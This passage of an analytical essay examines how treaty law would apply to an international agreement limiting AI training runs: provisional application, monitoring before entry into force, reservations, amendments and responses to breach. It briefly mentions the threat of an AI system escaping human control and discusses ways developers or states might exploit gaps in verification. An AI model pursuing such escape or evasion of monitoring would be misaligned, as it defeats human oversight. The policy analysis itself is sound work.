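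The treaty may provide for provisional application, or the states concerned may agree on it separately, for example in a second treaty or a conference resolution. It can begin on signature, on a set date or when a state gives notice. From then on, according to the International Law Commission, the state is legally bound to apply the provisions concerned and is responsible for any breach. The EU and the United Kingdom, for example, signed their trade and cooperation agreement on 30 December 2020 and applied it provisionally from 1 January 2021, four months before it entered into force.

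Provisional application can also let states use parts of a treaty that another state is blocking. Protocol No. 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights simplified the procedures of an overloaded court. It needed ratification by every party to the convention, and by 2009 only Russia had not ratified. That May, the parties agreed in Madrid that any of them could immediately accept some of the new procedures for cases against itself. Ten states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, did so by declaration, and Russia ratified the next year.

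That worked because a simpler procedure for cases against Germany did not depend on what Russia did. Under a training limit, the United States would want to know that China was stopping too, so provisional application would have to begin for both on the same day, after both had given notice. Otherwise one could be bound while the other was not, which is the risk they had avoided by requiring both to ratify before the treaty took effect.

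Syria used provisional application in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September and was due to become a party on 14 October, but declared that it would apply the convention immediately. The convention has no clause on provisional application. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, treated the declaration as a "request" to be passed on to the parties, and none of them objected. The legal basis was weak, because the International Law Commission considers that other states must expressly accept such a declaration and that silence is not enough.

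Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before Syria became a party. But the organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin again in 2017, when Syria should have had none left. Provisional application made Syria's duty start sooner, but it could not ensure that Syria declared its whole stockpile.

The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, led to a much longer dispute. Russia signed it in 1994 but never ratified it. Article 45 still required signatories to apply the treaty provisionally, to the extent that this was "not inconsistent" with their constitutions, laws or regulations. After the Russian state broke up the oil company Yukos, the company's main shareholders claimed compensation under the treaty. Russia replied that its law did not let such disputes go to international arbitration, so that part of the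 treaty had never applied.

The arbitrators disagreed and in 2014 awarded the shareholders about $50 billion. On their reading of the clause, the whole treaty applied provisionally if a country's law allowed provisional application as such, and otherwise none of it did. A Dutch court annulled the awards in 2016 after comparing the arbitration clause itself with Russian law, and an appeal court restored them in 2020. Russia had announced in 2009 that it would not become a party, but this did not end the claims, because the treaty protects for another twenty years any investments made during provisional application.

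A similar clause in an AI agreement could leave a training limit with little effect. If existing law gave a government no power to stop a private training run, applying the agreement provisionally "to the extent" of that law might not require the government to do anything. Without the clause, the government could be in breach from the first day, since the International Law Commission says that a state cannot normally use its own law as an excuse. A safer start would be duties that need no new legislation, such as exchanging estimates of governments' chip holdings or opening their own data centres to visits.

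The agreement should also say how provisional application ends. By default, a state can end it by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. The Commission decided not to add a standard notice period, because it wanted to keep the arrangement flexible and had found little practice to rely on. Immediate exit from a training limit would be dangerous, so negotiators could require several months' notice. They might also set a final date for provisional application, because a government that already has the benefits of a treaty may see little reason to take it through parliament. The guide mentions commodity agreements that never entered into force, though states kept extending their provisional application.

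### Building the monitoring first

States can set up a treaty's monitoring system before anyone has to obey the treaty. In November 1996, two months after the nuclear test ban opened for signature, its signatories created a preparatory commission and agreed to pay for it. The commission now runs about 300 stations and laboratories that monitor for underground shocks, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive material. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Because membership requires only signing the treaty, Russia could stay in the commission and keep its stations running after it revoked its ratification in 2023.

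The network does not oblige any state to refrain from testing, and detection did not stop North Korea, which never signed the treaty. The network also cannot always establish whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion. In those cases only an on-site inspection might settle the question, and inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

MIRI expects national authorities to prepare in a similar way, though its draft does not create a joint body for this work. Before the treaty takes effect, they would track clusters with more computing power than 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, prepare secure sites for chips that have to move, and train staff. Companies could install cameras and limits on data connections in advance, so that inspectors would only have to check them.

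A preparatory commission could coordinate this work, but it would need more cooperation from states than its nuclear counterpart does. Seismic stations can record an explosion on another continent without help from the state that caused it. Satellites can locate a large data centre, but their images do not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To learn much about training, an AI commission would need access to the buildings, which signatories would have to grant voluntarily or through provisional application of the treaty.

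### Pledges outside the treaty

Each government could also announce that it will observe the limit before the treaty takes effect. Such a pledge can be legally binding on its own. In 1974, in cases brought by Australia and New Zealand, the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself through public statements that it would end its atmospheric nuclear tests. The Court found that France had intended to be bound. A government that wants to stay free to change course can say that its moratorium is only a policy, or that it will last only as long as others show the same restraint.

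Conditional pledges are easy to make and to end. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. For AI training, simultaneous six-month pledges by two governments, renewable together, would require less trust from either government than an open-ended pledge by one of them. Each government would still need some way to check the other.

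### Training runs that straddle the date

A developer that expects a limit has a reason to train as much as possible before it takes effect, because under Article 28 the limit normally doesn't apply to a model finished by then. Such a model may even become more valuable once the limit applies, because competitors can no longer train one like it.

A large developer could reach the limit of 10^24 operations very quickly. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100 chips running at their full rated speed would take less than three hours. In a thirty-day waiting period, they could perform about 260 times that many operations. Real training is slower, but at half the speed they could still perform about 130 times the limit.

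The draft's lower limit of 10^23 operations for further training reduces the reward for training a large model before the agreement takes effect, but doesn't remove it, because the developer may still keep and use the model. The lower limit covers any training of "an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". The earlier draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same rule. Neither draft defines when an AI has been "created", so it is unclear whether the lower limit applies to a model that is still being trained when the agreement takes effect.

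Suppose that the agreement enters into force for Norland on 1 March. On 23 February a Norland company starts a run on about 2,300 H100 chips which, at half their rated speed, perform about 10^23 operations a day. The company plans to use 2 × 10^24 operations over twenty days and to finish on 14 March. By the end of February it has used 6 × 10^23. The agreement could then apply in three ways:

| Reading | Operations still allowed | Last day of training | Total used |
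|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run counts towards the limit of 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 | 4 March | 10^24 |
| Only operations from 1 March count towards that limit | 10^24 | 10 March | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| The partly trained model is an existing AI | 10^23 | 1 March | 7 × 10^23 |

The company would prefer to count operations only from 1 March and argue that including February makes the limit retroactive. Norland's regulator can reasonably reply that Article 28 protects acts that took place, and situations that ceased to exist, before the treaty took effect, and this run had not ceased by then. Counting the February operations does not make them unlawful, and only determines how much the company may do in March. The draft also sets its limit for a "training run", not for the part of one that falls after a certain day.

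Choosing between counting the whole run and treating the model as an existing AI is harder. The draft defines AI by what a system does, and a partly trained language model can already perform many tasks. The company could say that it has not created an AI until initial training is complete, but under the draft's definition the model existed on 28 February, and the company gets one more day.

A run of this size also needs the inspectors' written approval before it begins. Nobody could have obtained that approval for a run that started in February, and the draft has no rule for this case. The cautious course for the company is to pause the run at midnight on 28 February and ask for permission to continue. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a pause would mainly delay the run. Under the earlier draft, a request would count as approved if the new agency neither responded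 within thirty days nor gave notice that it needed longer. That rule is risky because the agency may receive hundreds of requests in its first week.

A transitional clause could remove most of these doubts by requiring any run above the monitoring threshold to stop on the day the treaty takes effect, and by counting the saved model as an existing AI from then on. But the clause would penalise only companies that started too late. If the company had started on 9 February, it would have finished on 28 February with the full 2 × 10^24 operations, and it could still have added 10^23 more.

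Negotiators could weaken the incentive to rush by choosing an earlier cut-off date. Article 28 does not apply if the treaty shows a different intention, so the text could require parties to stop using any model trained above the limit after, for example, the day of adoption. The Montreal Protocol similarly measured cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals against consumption in 1986, the year before its adoption. A state generally could not enlarge its allowance by using more before the protocol took effect, though there was an exception for some factories already under construction. An early cut-off would discourage a rush only if developers expected the treaty to take effect. Regulators would also have to reconstruct past training from records that companies may have had no duty to keep.

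Compliance is hardest to check just after the treaty takes effect, because the ban on large training runs applies at once but parties have 120 days to register their chip clusters. In an appendix, MIRI sets out a faster timetable for the larger clusters. The times below assume that the chips run at their full rated speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Monitoring planned by | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^23 operations |
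|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 11.7 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days | 73 days |

In each row, monitoring begins shortly before a run started from scratch on the first day could reach 10^24 operations. The timetable works less well for existing models, because a cluster of 1,000 chips could use up the allowance for further training in just over a day, more than a week before monitoring was due to start. A run that began before entry into force would also have a head start.

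The last row also conflicts with Article V of the agreement, which requires parties to register all covered clusters within 120 days. The appendix allows about two years to find the smallest ones, so a party that followed the appendix would be in breach. Both problems would be smaller if the United States and China applied the registration duty provisionally from signature, because the 120 days could then run while their legislatures were still considering ratification.

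## Working out which parties owe what to which others

Russia joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in August 2012, but for its first four months WTO agreements did not apply between Russia and the United States. Both had used a clause that lets a member refuse treaty relations with a newcomer, so they owed their trade commitments to the other members but not to each other.

A list of parties shows which states a treaty binds, but not always which other parties each state owes duties to. A treaty with five parties has ten pairs, and the duties can differ from pair to pair. These differences usually come from reservations, clauses on states that join later, amendments that only some parties accept, or overlapping treaties with different members.

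### Reservations and objections

A reservation is a statement by which a state, when it signs or joins a treaty, excludes or changes the effect of some provision for itself. Under the International Law Commission's guidelines (Centre for International Law, *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties*, 2011), such a statement is a reservation "however phrased or named", even if a government calls it an "understanding". Norway's declaration on private companies under the Council of Europe's AI convention is different, because the treaty itself provides for each party to make a choice.

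Articles 19 to 23 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties cover reservations. A state may make a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty allows only specified reservations that don't include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The reservation must be in writing, and a state that makes it when signing must confirm it when ratifying. Other states can then accept it or object. A state that does not object within twelve months of being notified is treated as having accepted it, though a state that joins the treaty later has at least until the day it joins to object.

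When one state accepts another's reservation to a treaty, either can rely on it against the other. Libya joined the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations in 1977 with a reservation about diplomatic bags, which the convention forbids host governments to open. Under the reservation, Libya could ask to open a bag it strongly suspected, with an embassy official present, and send the bag back if the embassy refused. Britain accepted the reservation by not objecting. It could therefore have made the same request of Libya in April 1984, after someone inside the Libyan embassy in London shot dead a police officer, but it let the embassy's bags leave unopened.

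If a state objects to another state's reservation, the treaty still takes effect between the two unless the objecting state "definitely" says otherwise. Where the treaty does take effect, the provision the reservation concerns does not apply between them, to the extent of the reservation.

Some objections exclude more of a treaty than the reservation itself does. In 1985 the Netherlands objected to any reservation to the Vienna Convention that excluded the dispute procedures in Article 66. It said it would also treat the connected rules in Part V, on how treaties end, as not applying between itself and any state that made such a reservation. China made one in 1997. On the Dutch view, the two states would therefore have to rely on customary law for many of the rules on ending an AI treaty between them.

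These rules assume a valid reservation. *Reservations as Unilateral Acts* describes a shift away from a "contractual model", under which the reactions of the other states alone decided whether a reservation had effect. Lawyers now ask first whether the treaty allows the reservation. *Article 21. Legal effects of reservations and of objections to reservations*, a chapter in a commentary on the Vienna Convention, treats an impermissible reservation as null and void. Another state cannot make it valid by accepting it. According to the International Law Commission, if acceptance had that effect, two parties could rewrite between themselves a provision that the whole treaty depends on.

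The position of the state that made the void reservation is less clear. Under the Commission's guidelines, it is presumed to be bound by the treaty without the reservation unless it shows a different intention. A government that joined a training limit on condition that its armed forces were exempt would certainly show a different intention, and might then count as never having joined.

### Five states and one reservation

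A hypothetical treaty takes effect after two ratifications. It forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, and each party must admit any other party's inspectors to any data centre within 24 hours of a request. States A and B ratify. State C ratifies with a valid reservation requiring thirty days' notice for inspections of data centres on military bases. A objects to the reservation and B accepts it. State D signs but does not ratify, and state E does neither.

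| Pair | What they owe each other |
|---|---|
| A and B | The whole treaty |
| A and C | The training limit, and inspection of civilian data centres within 24 hours. Neither has to admit the other's inspectors to military bases |
| B and C | The training limit, inspection of civilian data centres within 24 hours, and inspection of military bases after thirty days |
| D with A, B or C | D must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The other state owes D nothing under the treaty |
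| E with A, B, C or D | Nothing under the treaty |

A, which objected, ends up worse off than B, which accepted. B's inspectors can enter C's bases after thirty days, while A's cannot enter at all, because under the Commission's guidelines neither the original clause nor C's version applies between an objector and the reserving state. A may still have good reasons to object. It avoids appearing to agree to thirty days, and it can keep pressing C to withdraw the reservation, which C may do at any time. If C had excluded its bases from inspection altogether, neither A nor B would have had access, whether they accepted or objected.

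Now suppose that A also declares that it does not want the treaty to take effect between itself and C.

| Duty between A and C | A only objects | A also opposes treaty relations |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Each owes it to the other | Neither owes it |
| Inspection of civilian data centres | Within 24 hours | None |
| Inspection of military bases | None | None |

A has lost the right to inspect C's civilian data centres and gained very little, because it still owes B the duty not to train a model above the limit. C is in the same position. Opposing treaty relations works as a sanction when a treaty provides separate benefits, such as lower tariffs, but here it mostly harms A.

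### Refusing a newcomer

Russia and the United States initially used Article XIII of the WTO's founding agreement to avoid applying the WTO agreements to each other. The article lets either state refuse, but only when one of them joins, and an existing member must give notice before the other members approve the newcomer's terms. The United States refused because a 1974 law did not allow permanent normal trade terms for Russia, so applying the agreements would have immediately put the United States in breach of them. Congress changed the law in December 2012, and both governments withdrew their refusals that month.

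Under the WTO clause, a member that does nothing has treaty relations with the newcomer. The 1980 Hague convention on child abduction, which requires the return of children wrongfully taken to another country, has the opposite default. Under its Article 38, an accession takes effect only towards parties that declare they accept it. Russia acceded in 2011, and more than a decade later the United States had still not accepted its accession. An American parent therefore cannot use the convention to recover a child taken to Russia, although both countries are parties. States that belonged to the Hague Conference when it drew up the text join by ratification instead, and other parties cannot refuse them.

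Under the Hague Child Abduction Convention, a country that accedes has treaty relations only with the parties that accept its accession. This default makes sense because a court that sends a child back has to trust the courts in the other country. Recognising another country's AI tests requires similar trust, so an evaluation agreement could use the same clause.

### Amendments that bind some and adjustments that bind all

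Unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it (Article 40 of the Vienna Convention). A state that joins after the amendment becomes a party to both versions unless it says otherwise. If states A and B have agreed to a limit of 10^24 operations and only A accepts an amendment lowering it to 10^23, they still owe each other the old limit. If a third state, Norland, joins later, by default it owes A the new limit and B the old one.

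The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has been amended several times, and each amendment binds only the parties that ratify it. Its 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, which are strong greenhouse gases, took effect in January 2019. The United States had been a party to the protocol since the beginning, but it was not bound by the amendment until after the Senate approved it in 2022.

Article 2(9) of the Protocol gives the parties a faster way to "adjust" the cuts for substances it already covers. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority among both the developing countries and the other countries voting. An adjustment binds every party without ratification, normally six months after the depositary circulates it.

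At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol changed it by both adjustment and amendment. The adjustment turned a 50 per cent cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals into a complete phase-out by 2000, and it bound every party from March 1991. The amendment added new chemicals and created a fund for developing countries. It took effect in August 1992, but only for the parties that had ratified it.

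### Overlapping treaties

States often write a new treaty on an old subject, and some parties to the old one don't join. Article 30 of the Vienna Convention then determines what each pair of states owe each other, unless the treaties contain their own rule. Two states that belong to both treaties follow the later one where the two conflict. If one state belongs to both and the other to only one, the treaty they share governs. The 1907 Hague convention on land warfare already had a similar rule. It replaced the 1899 convention between the states that ratified it, while the 1899 convention stayed in force for its signatories that did not ratify the new one (National Security Archive, *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land*, 1907).

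Two training limits rarely conflict, because a state can satisfy both by keeping to the lower number. Agreements on information are more likely to conflict. Suppose Norland promises under one treaty to share every dangerous test result with all the parties, and later promises a smaller group, under another treaty, to keep the group's results secret. If the group's tests produce a dangerous result, Norland must break one of the promises. Article 30 does not excuse Norland, which remains responsible to whichever states it breaks its promise to.

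### When one outsider released everyone

Some treaties on the laws of war have made states' duties strictly reciprocal. Under Article 2 of the 1907 Hague convention, the rules applied only between parties, "and then only if all the belligerents are parties to the Convention". The 1906 Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers had a similar clause, which Cameron (2016) quotes in *The ICRC in the First World War*. States included these clauses because an army fighting alongside allies against several enemies did not want to follow rules that some of the others could ignore.

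The First World War began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, which had signed the Hague convention but not ratified it. Read literally, Article 2 meant that the convention did not apply to any of the belligerents from the first day of the war. The Ottoman Empire's late ratification raised the same problem. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross, which watched over these rules, needed most of the war to settle its view. It published its reading of the clauses in July 1917 and a revised one in January 1918, according to Cameron's notes.

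The Hague rules covered the treatment of prisoners, of whom the First World War produced between 6.6 and 9 million (Wylie and Cameron 2018, *The impact of the First World War on the law*). The belligerents did not simply drop the rules, and some arrangements went beyond them, such as sending sick prisoners to recover in neutral countries. But any government that wanted an excuse to ignore the rules could cite the clause. Defendants at Nuremberg cited it after the Second World War, and the tribunal answered that by 1939 the Hague rules had become customary law, which applied whether or not the clause's condition was met.

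States dropped the all-parties condition in 1929, twenty years earlier than is often said. According to a wartime manual of the US War Department, the two Geneva Conventions of that year did not require all the belligerents to be parties, so each state that had ratified them was bound towards the others that had. Germany and Britain were parties to the 1929 convention on prisoners, but the Soviet Union was not. Germany therefore owed the convention's duties to Britain, while German leaders used the Soviet absence as a reason to deny those protections to Soviet prisoners, of whom about three million died.

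Article 2, which is the same in all four 1949 Geneva Conventions, kept the 1929 rule that parties remain bound among themselves and added that they are also bound towards a non-party that "accepts and applies" the convention. According to the *Commentary on the Third Geneva Convention*, the article's main advance was to state which kinds of conflict the conventions apply to, since governments had generally understood the earlier ones to cover only declared wars.

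Under an all-parties clause, a training limit would apply only while every state with large data centres was a party. One government could then release the United States and China from their duties to each other by hosting a few thousand chips and refusing to join. Serbia, also an outsider, had this effect on other states in 1914.

### From a ban on gas to a ban on using it first

In 1922 five naval powers signed a treaty in Washington that banned poison gas in war, but the treaty also dealt with submarines. France refused to ratify it because of the submarine provisions (Zanders, 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*), and the gas ban never took effect for any of the five.

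The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did not require every state to join. It banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war among the states that did, which agreed "to be bound as between themselves". It entered into force in February 1928 and had 146 parties in April 2025. Zanders infers from the wording that a party could use gas against an enemy that had not joined, and that if one party used gas, its victim could reply with gas. The Protocol did not forbid making or storing the weapons, so armies had the means to reply.

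Many governments confirmed this in reservations. According to NTI, an American organisation working on nuclear, chemical and biological threats, France's reservation of May 1926 said that it was bound only towards other parties, and would cease to be bound towards any enemy whose armed forces or allies broke the Protocol. So an attack by one member of an alliance could expose the other members to gas, even if they had kept the rules. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* concludes that the reservations, together with the Protocol's contractual character, made it an agreement not to use these weapons first.

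The reservations also differed. *Geneva Protocol 1925* lists both French conditions for Britain and the Soviet Union, no conditions for Sweden and Switzerland, and an American reservation of 1975 that covers only chemical weapons. If an enemy had attacked Britain and the United States with anthrax in 1975, Britain's reservation would have released it from the Protocol's ban on germ warfare, but the United States would still have been bound. Both countries had joined, or were about to join, a treaty that banned even having such weapons.

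The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ended most of these differences. A party to either promises "never under any circumstances" to acquire the weapons, whatever its enemies do. Zanders notes that most parties have withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol to avoid contradicting these later promises. They could do this because an army attacked with gas has other ways to hit back.

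### Duties a state cannot split

In his 1957 and 1958 reports to the International Law Commission on the law of treaties, the British lawyer Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice explained why some treaties divide into obligations between pairs of parties much more easily than others. His *Law of Treaties* (1959) then covered the effects of treaties between the parties.

Many duties in a multilateral treaty are owed between pairs of states. France can grant immunity to Japan's diplomats and withhold it from another country's. Fitzmaurice contrasted these with interdependent obligations, which each party performs only because all the others do, and gave disarmament as the standard example. A state that scraps a battleship gives it up in relation to every other party, and if one rival keeps its battleships, the bargain has failed for all the others. He also recognised duties that do not depend on exchange,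 such as those in human rights treaties. A government cannot justify torturing its citizens by pointing out that another party does the same.

The law of treaties has kept parts of this scheme. Article 60 gives parties a wider right to suspend a treaty when a breach radically changes every party's position. Under Article 41, two parties may not make a side agreement that affects the rights of the others or defeats the treaty's purpose. Two parties to a training limit could therefore agree on a stricter limit between themselves, but could not allow each other larger runs.

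A training limit is an interdependent obligation. It is indivisible, because Norland cannot keep the limit towards Japan while breaking it towards Brazil. The duty not to torture is also indivisible, so indivisibility alone does not make an obligation interdependent. A training limit is interdependent because a government would accept it on the condition that others do too. If the United States stopped alone, it would give up its lead for a delay that MIRI estimates at around six months.

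The best argument against this view is that a government might think very large models are too dangerous to build, whatever other states do. For that government, the limit would resemble the duty not to torture, and it could accept wording like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But if the danger is a system that escapes human control, it threatens Norland equally when a foreign company builds it, so Norland's restraint removes only one source of the danger. A government with this belief has even more reason to care what other states do, though it has less reason to resume training when one of them cheats.

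Agreements on evaluation contain several duties of different kinds:

| Duty | Can a party perform it towards some states only? | Is it worth performing alone? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test one's own developers' models | No | Yes | Independent of what others do |
| Share test results | Yes | Sometimes | Pair by pair |
| Accept another state's tests | Yes | Sometimes | Pair by pair |
| Stop training or release if a model fails | No | Much less | Interdependent |

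Japan can send its test results to Singapore and to nobody else. It can accept one foreign institute's work and repeat another's. The duty in the last row is different, because a government that holds back a model after a failed test is at the same disadvantage as under a training limit if its rivals release theirs. The "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that Scholefield and colleagues propose includes both duties that a state can carry out with one partner at a time and duties that disadvantage it unless its rivals do the same.

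Sharing information with some parties but not others is harder in practice than on paper. If Japan trusts Singapore but not Norland, and Singapore passes everything on to Norland, Norland gets Japan's information anyway. Accepting certificates can cause a similar problem. If Japan accepts any certificate from Singapore, and Singapore certifies models based on Norland's easier tests, developers will go to Norland. An agreement can address both problems by forbidding onward sharing without consent and by limiting recognition to tests that an institute has carried out itself.

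### Whether to allow reservations

The reciprocal effect in Article 21 normally discourages reservations, because a state that excuses itself from a duty also excuses the other parties from that duty towards it. This works for sharing results. If Japan reserves the right to withhold findings about biological weapons, Singapore may withhold its own from Japan, and Japan has to decide whether secrecy is worth losing them. Negotiators can safely allow reservations of this kind, and may attract more parties by doing so.

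Reciprocity does not discourage reservations to a training limit. If C reserves the right to train military models with up to 10^25 operations, and A and B accept, each of them may in principle do the same towards C. But A and B still owe each other the limit of 10^24, so neither can use this freedom, and only C can train the larger models. Under the Commission's guidelines, some duties cannot be applied reciprocally, and a reservation to such a duty leaves the other parties' duties unchanged.

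Article 20 gives some protection if the text says nothing about reservations. A reservation needs acceptance by every party if few states negotiated the treaty and its purpose shows that each consented only on the basis that the whole treaty would apply between all of them. A training limit negotiated among five governments would probably meet that test. One negotiated among fifty might fail it because too many states took part, however interdependent their duties were, and C's reservation would then need acceptance by only one other state. The problem does not arise with only two parties, because a "reservation" to a bilateral treaty is a proposal to renegotiate it.

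The simple solution is a clause that forbids reservations to the limit and to the inspections that support it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the nuclear test ban and the Montreal Protocol all have one, though the first two allow some reservations to their technical parts. Such a clause does not guarantee equal duties. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and then passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The clause does not cover these provisions because they are not reservations. American law does not excuse a breach of the convention, but other parties would have to challenge the United States over it. A parliament considering an AI treaty could write similar exceptions for military data centres into national law.

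### Changing the limit by vote

The rule in Article 40 would be particularly harmful for a training limit. If an amendment lowers the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 operations and only some parties accept it, those parties must stop at a tenth of what the others may use. Cautious governments would each wait for their rivals to accept first, so the amendment would bring back the problem that the entry-into-force condition was supposed to solve.

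The other difficulty is how slowly treaty changes take effect. MIRI cites a rate at which training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a limit on training would have become about twice as loose in the roughly eight months the London adjustment took to bind everyone, and about ten times as loose in the more than 25 months the London amendment took to bind anyone.

A decision to change the numerical limit should bind all parties, as under the Montreal Protocol, and the agreement should set bounds on such decisions. It might allow the parties to lower the limit by up to a factor of ten in any two years, but require an ordinary amendment for new duties, such as a limit on research into training methods. An ordinary amendment should not take effect for any party until both the United States and China have accepted it.

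Governments may resist promising to obey a limit that has not yet been set. In the United States, such a limit may also be unenforceable in court. In 2006, in a case about a pesticide covered by the Montreal Protocol, a federal appeals court held that the parties' later decisions on exemptions were not law that American courts could enforce. The case did not concern adjustments, which Congress had provided for in legislation. An AI treaty would need similar legislation to let a regulator apply each new limit to American companies as it came into force.

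The voting rule is harder to choose. MIRI's council has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus, so neither can be outvoted. A larger body could require the agreement of both, plus a majority of the other parties, much as the Montreal Protocol requires majorities in two groups of countries. Under either rule, the United States or China could block a reduction in the limit. A government that wanted larger models would only need to do that, because better training methods would loosen the limit every year.

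Negotiators could reverse that default so that the limit fell by a factor of three each year, from 10^24 operations to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two, unless the parties voted to keep it unchanged. A government that wanted to relax the limit would then have to persuade the others. The factor of three is only an estimate, and if training methods improved more slowly, the schedule would ban models that nobody had thought dangerous when the parties agreed on the text. The parties could vote to correct that, but a single state with a veto could now block the correction.

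## When a party breaks the treaty or leaves it

A treaty stays in force when one of its parties breaks it. Article 42 of the Vienna Convention, the United Nations treaty on the law of treaties, lets the other parties suspend or end their duties only on a ground in the treaty or the Convention. Article 60 provides the ground for a breach. The International Court of Justice has treated that article as largely a statement of customary international law, so it would probably apply to the United States too.

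### What Article 60 allows

Article 60 covers only a "material" breach. A party commits one if it repudiates the treaty without a legal ground, or violates a provision that is essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The test is the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation, so on a literal reading, a run that exceeded an essential limit of 10^24 operations by one per cent would be a material breach. Some lawyers think that only a significant violation counts. Turning inspectors away can also be a material breach, because nobody can check the limit without them.

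If the treaty has two parties, the innocent one may suspend or end it. If it has more, the other parties have three options:

| Who acts | What it may do | Use under a training limit |
|---|---|---|
| All the other parties, unanimously | Suspend or end the treaty, either towards the state at fault or for everyone | One friend of that state can block it |
| A party that the breach specially affects | Suspend the treaty between itself and the state at fault | It can turn away that state's inspectors, but cannot resume training towards that state alone |
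| Any innocent party, if such a breach "radically changes the position of every party" | Suspend the treaty with respect to itself | It can resume training |

The last row covers interdependent obligations, such as a training limit. If one party to a disarmament treaty rearms, the others may be in danger long before they could all agree on a response, so each is allowed to act alone. But it may only suspend the treaty, and under Article 72 it must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's return to operation. That rule works poorly for a training limit, because a government that suspended the limit for two months could let a company train a very large model and keep it for years. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, so negotiators could require parties to delete any such model, or lock it away, when the limit resumes.

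A state that wants to suspend must tell the other parties in writing what it plans to do and why (Articles 65 and 67). It must then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency", which the Convention does not define. In ninety days, 100,000 H100 chips at half their rated speed could perform about 385 times the limit of 10^24 operations, so any government accusing a rival of a secret run would claim urgency. If another party objects, the two sides must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, either side can normally ask for conciliation under Article 66, but not in a dispute between the United States and China, since neither has accepted that article. A state can also lose the right to rely on a breach if it knew about the breach and carried on as before (Article 45).

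A state that ends a treaty before the other party has broken it risks remaining bound by it. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its share of the work, and Czechoslovakia began building a channel to divert the river on its own. In May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Czechoslovakia had not broken the treaty by building the channel, only by diverting the water that October, so Hungary had acted too early. The treaty remained in force, although both sides had broken it. By the same reasoning, a government that builds a large data centre has not yet exceeded a training limit, though it may have broken a separate duty to declare its chips.

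### Countermeasures

The law of state responsibility also allows countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that a state takes against a wrongdoer to make it comply. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must first call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its countermeasures must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and they must stop once the other state complies.

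A state can take countermeasures against minor breaches as well as material ones, and it can do so by suspending duties it owes under an unrelated treaty. For example, the United States could respond to a secret Chinese training run by withholding trade concessions. However, a countermeasure excuses a state only towards the wrongdoer. If the United States exceeded the training limit in response to China's breach, it would still violate its duty to Japan, which had done nothing wrong. In a treaty with more than two parties, a government that wants to resume training therefore has to rely on Article 60.

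### Greece's defence in 2011

Greece once argued for a simpler rule, under which a state need not keep its side of a bargain while the other side fails to keep its own (*exceptio non adimpleti contractus*). In 1995 Greece had promised not to object if its neighbour, now called North Macedonia, applied to join international organisations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". Greece objected anyway at a NATO summit in April 2008, because the two had not settled their dispute over the name, and North Macedonia sued.

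Greece offered three fallback defences in the International Court of Justice case *Application of the Interim Accord of 13 September 1995* (2011): the *exceptio*, partial suspension under Article 60, and countermeasures. All three required Greece to show that Macedonia had broken the accord and that Greece had objected in response. Greece alleged several breaches, including hostile school textbooks, billboards in Skopje with an altered Greek flag, and bad faith in the talks over the name. The judges found only one breach: Macedonia's army had used a symbol from the country's old flag.

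But the army had stopped using the symbol in 2004, four years before the summit, and the Court did not accept that the breach was material or that Greece had objected because of it. The Court ruled against Greece by fifteen votes to one, according to the International Law Observer.

The Court left open whether the *exceptio* still exists in international law. Judge Simma (2011), in *Opinion individuelle de M. le juge Simma*, thought it should have said that the defence does not, because Article 60 already deals with the matter. His view is the safer one to plan on. If the defence did survive, a government could stop observing a training limit without notice, even if the other side's breach was not material, and give its reasons only once sued. It would still have to prove that it had stopped because of that breach, which Greece could not do.

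### An undeclared training run

Suppose the United States, China, Japan and the imaginary state of Norland are parties to a treaty that limits AI training. Satellite images and a whistleblower suggest that Norland has trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations at a site it never declared. Norland denies it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give a party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint against it and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then order an inspection, and the party would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the party give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the agreement would permit sabotage or military strikes against the offending AI project.

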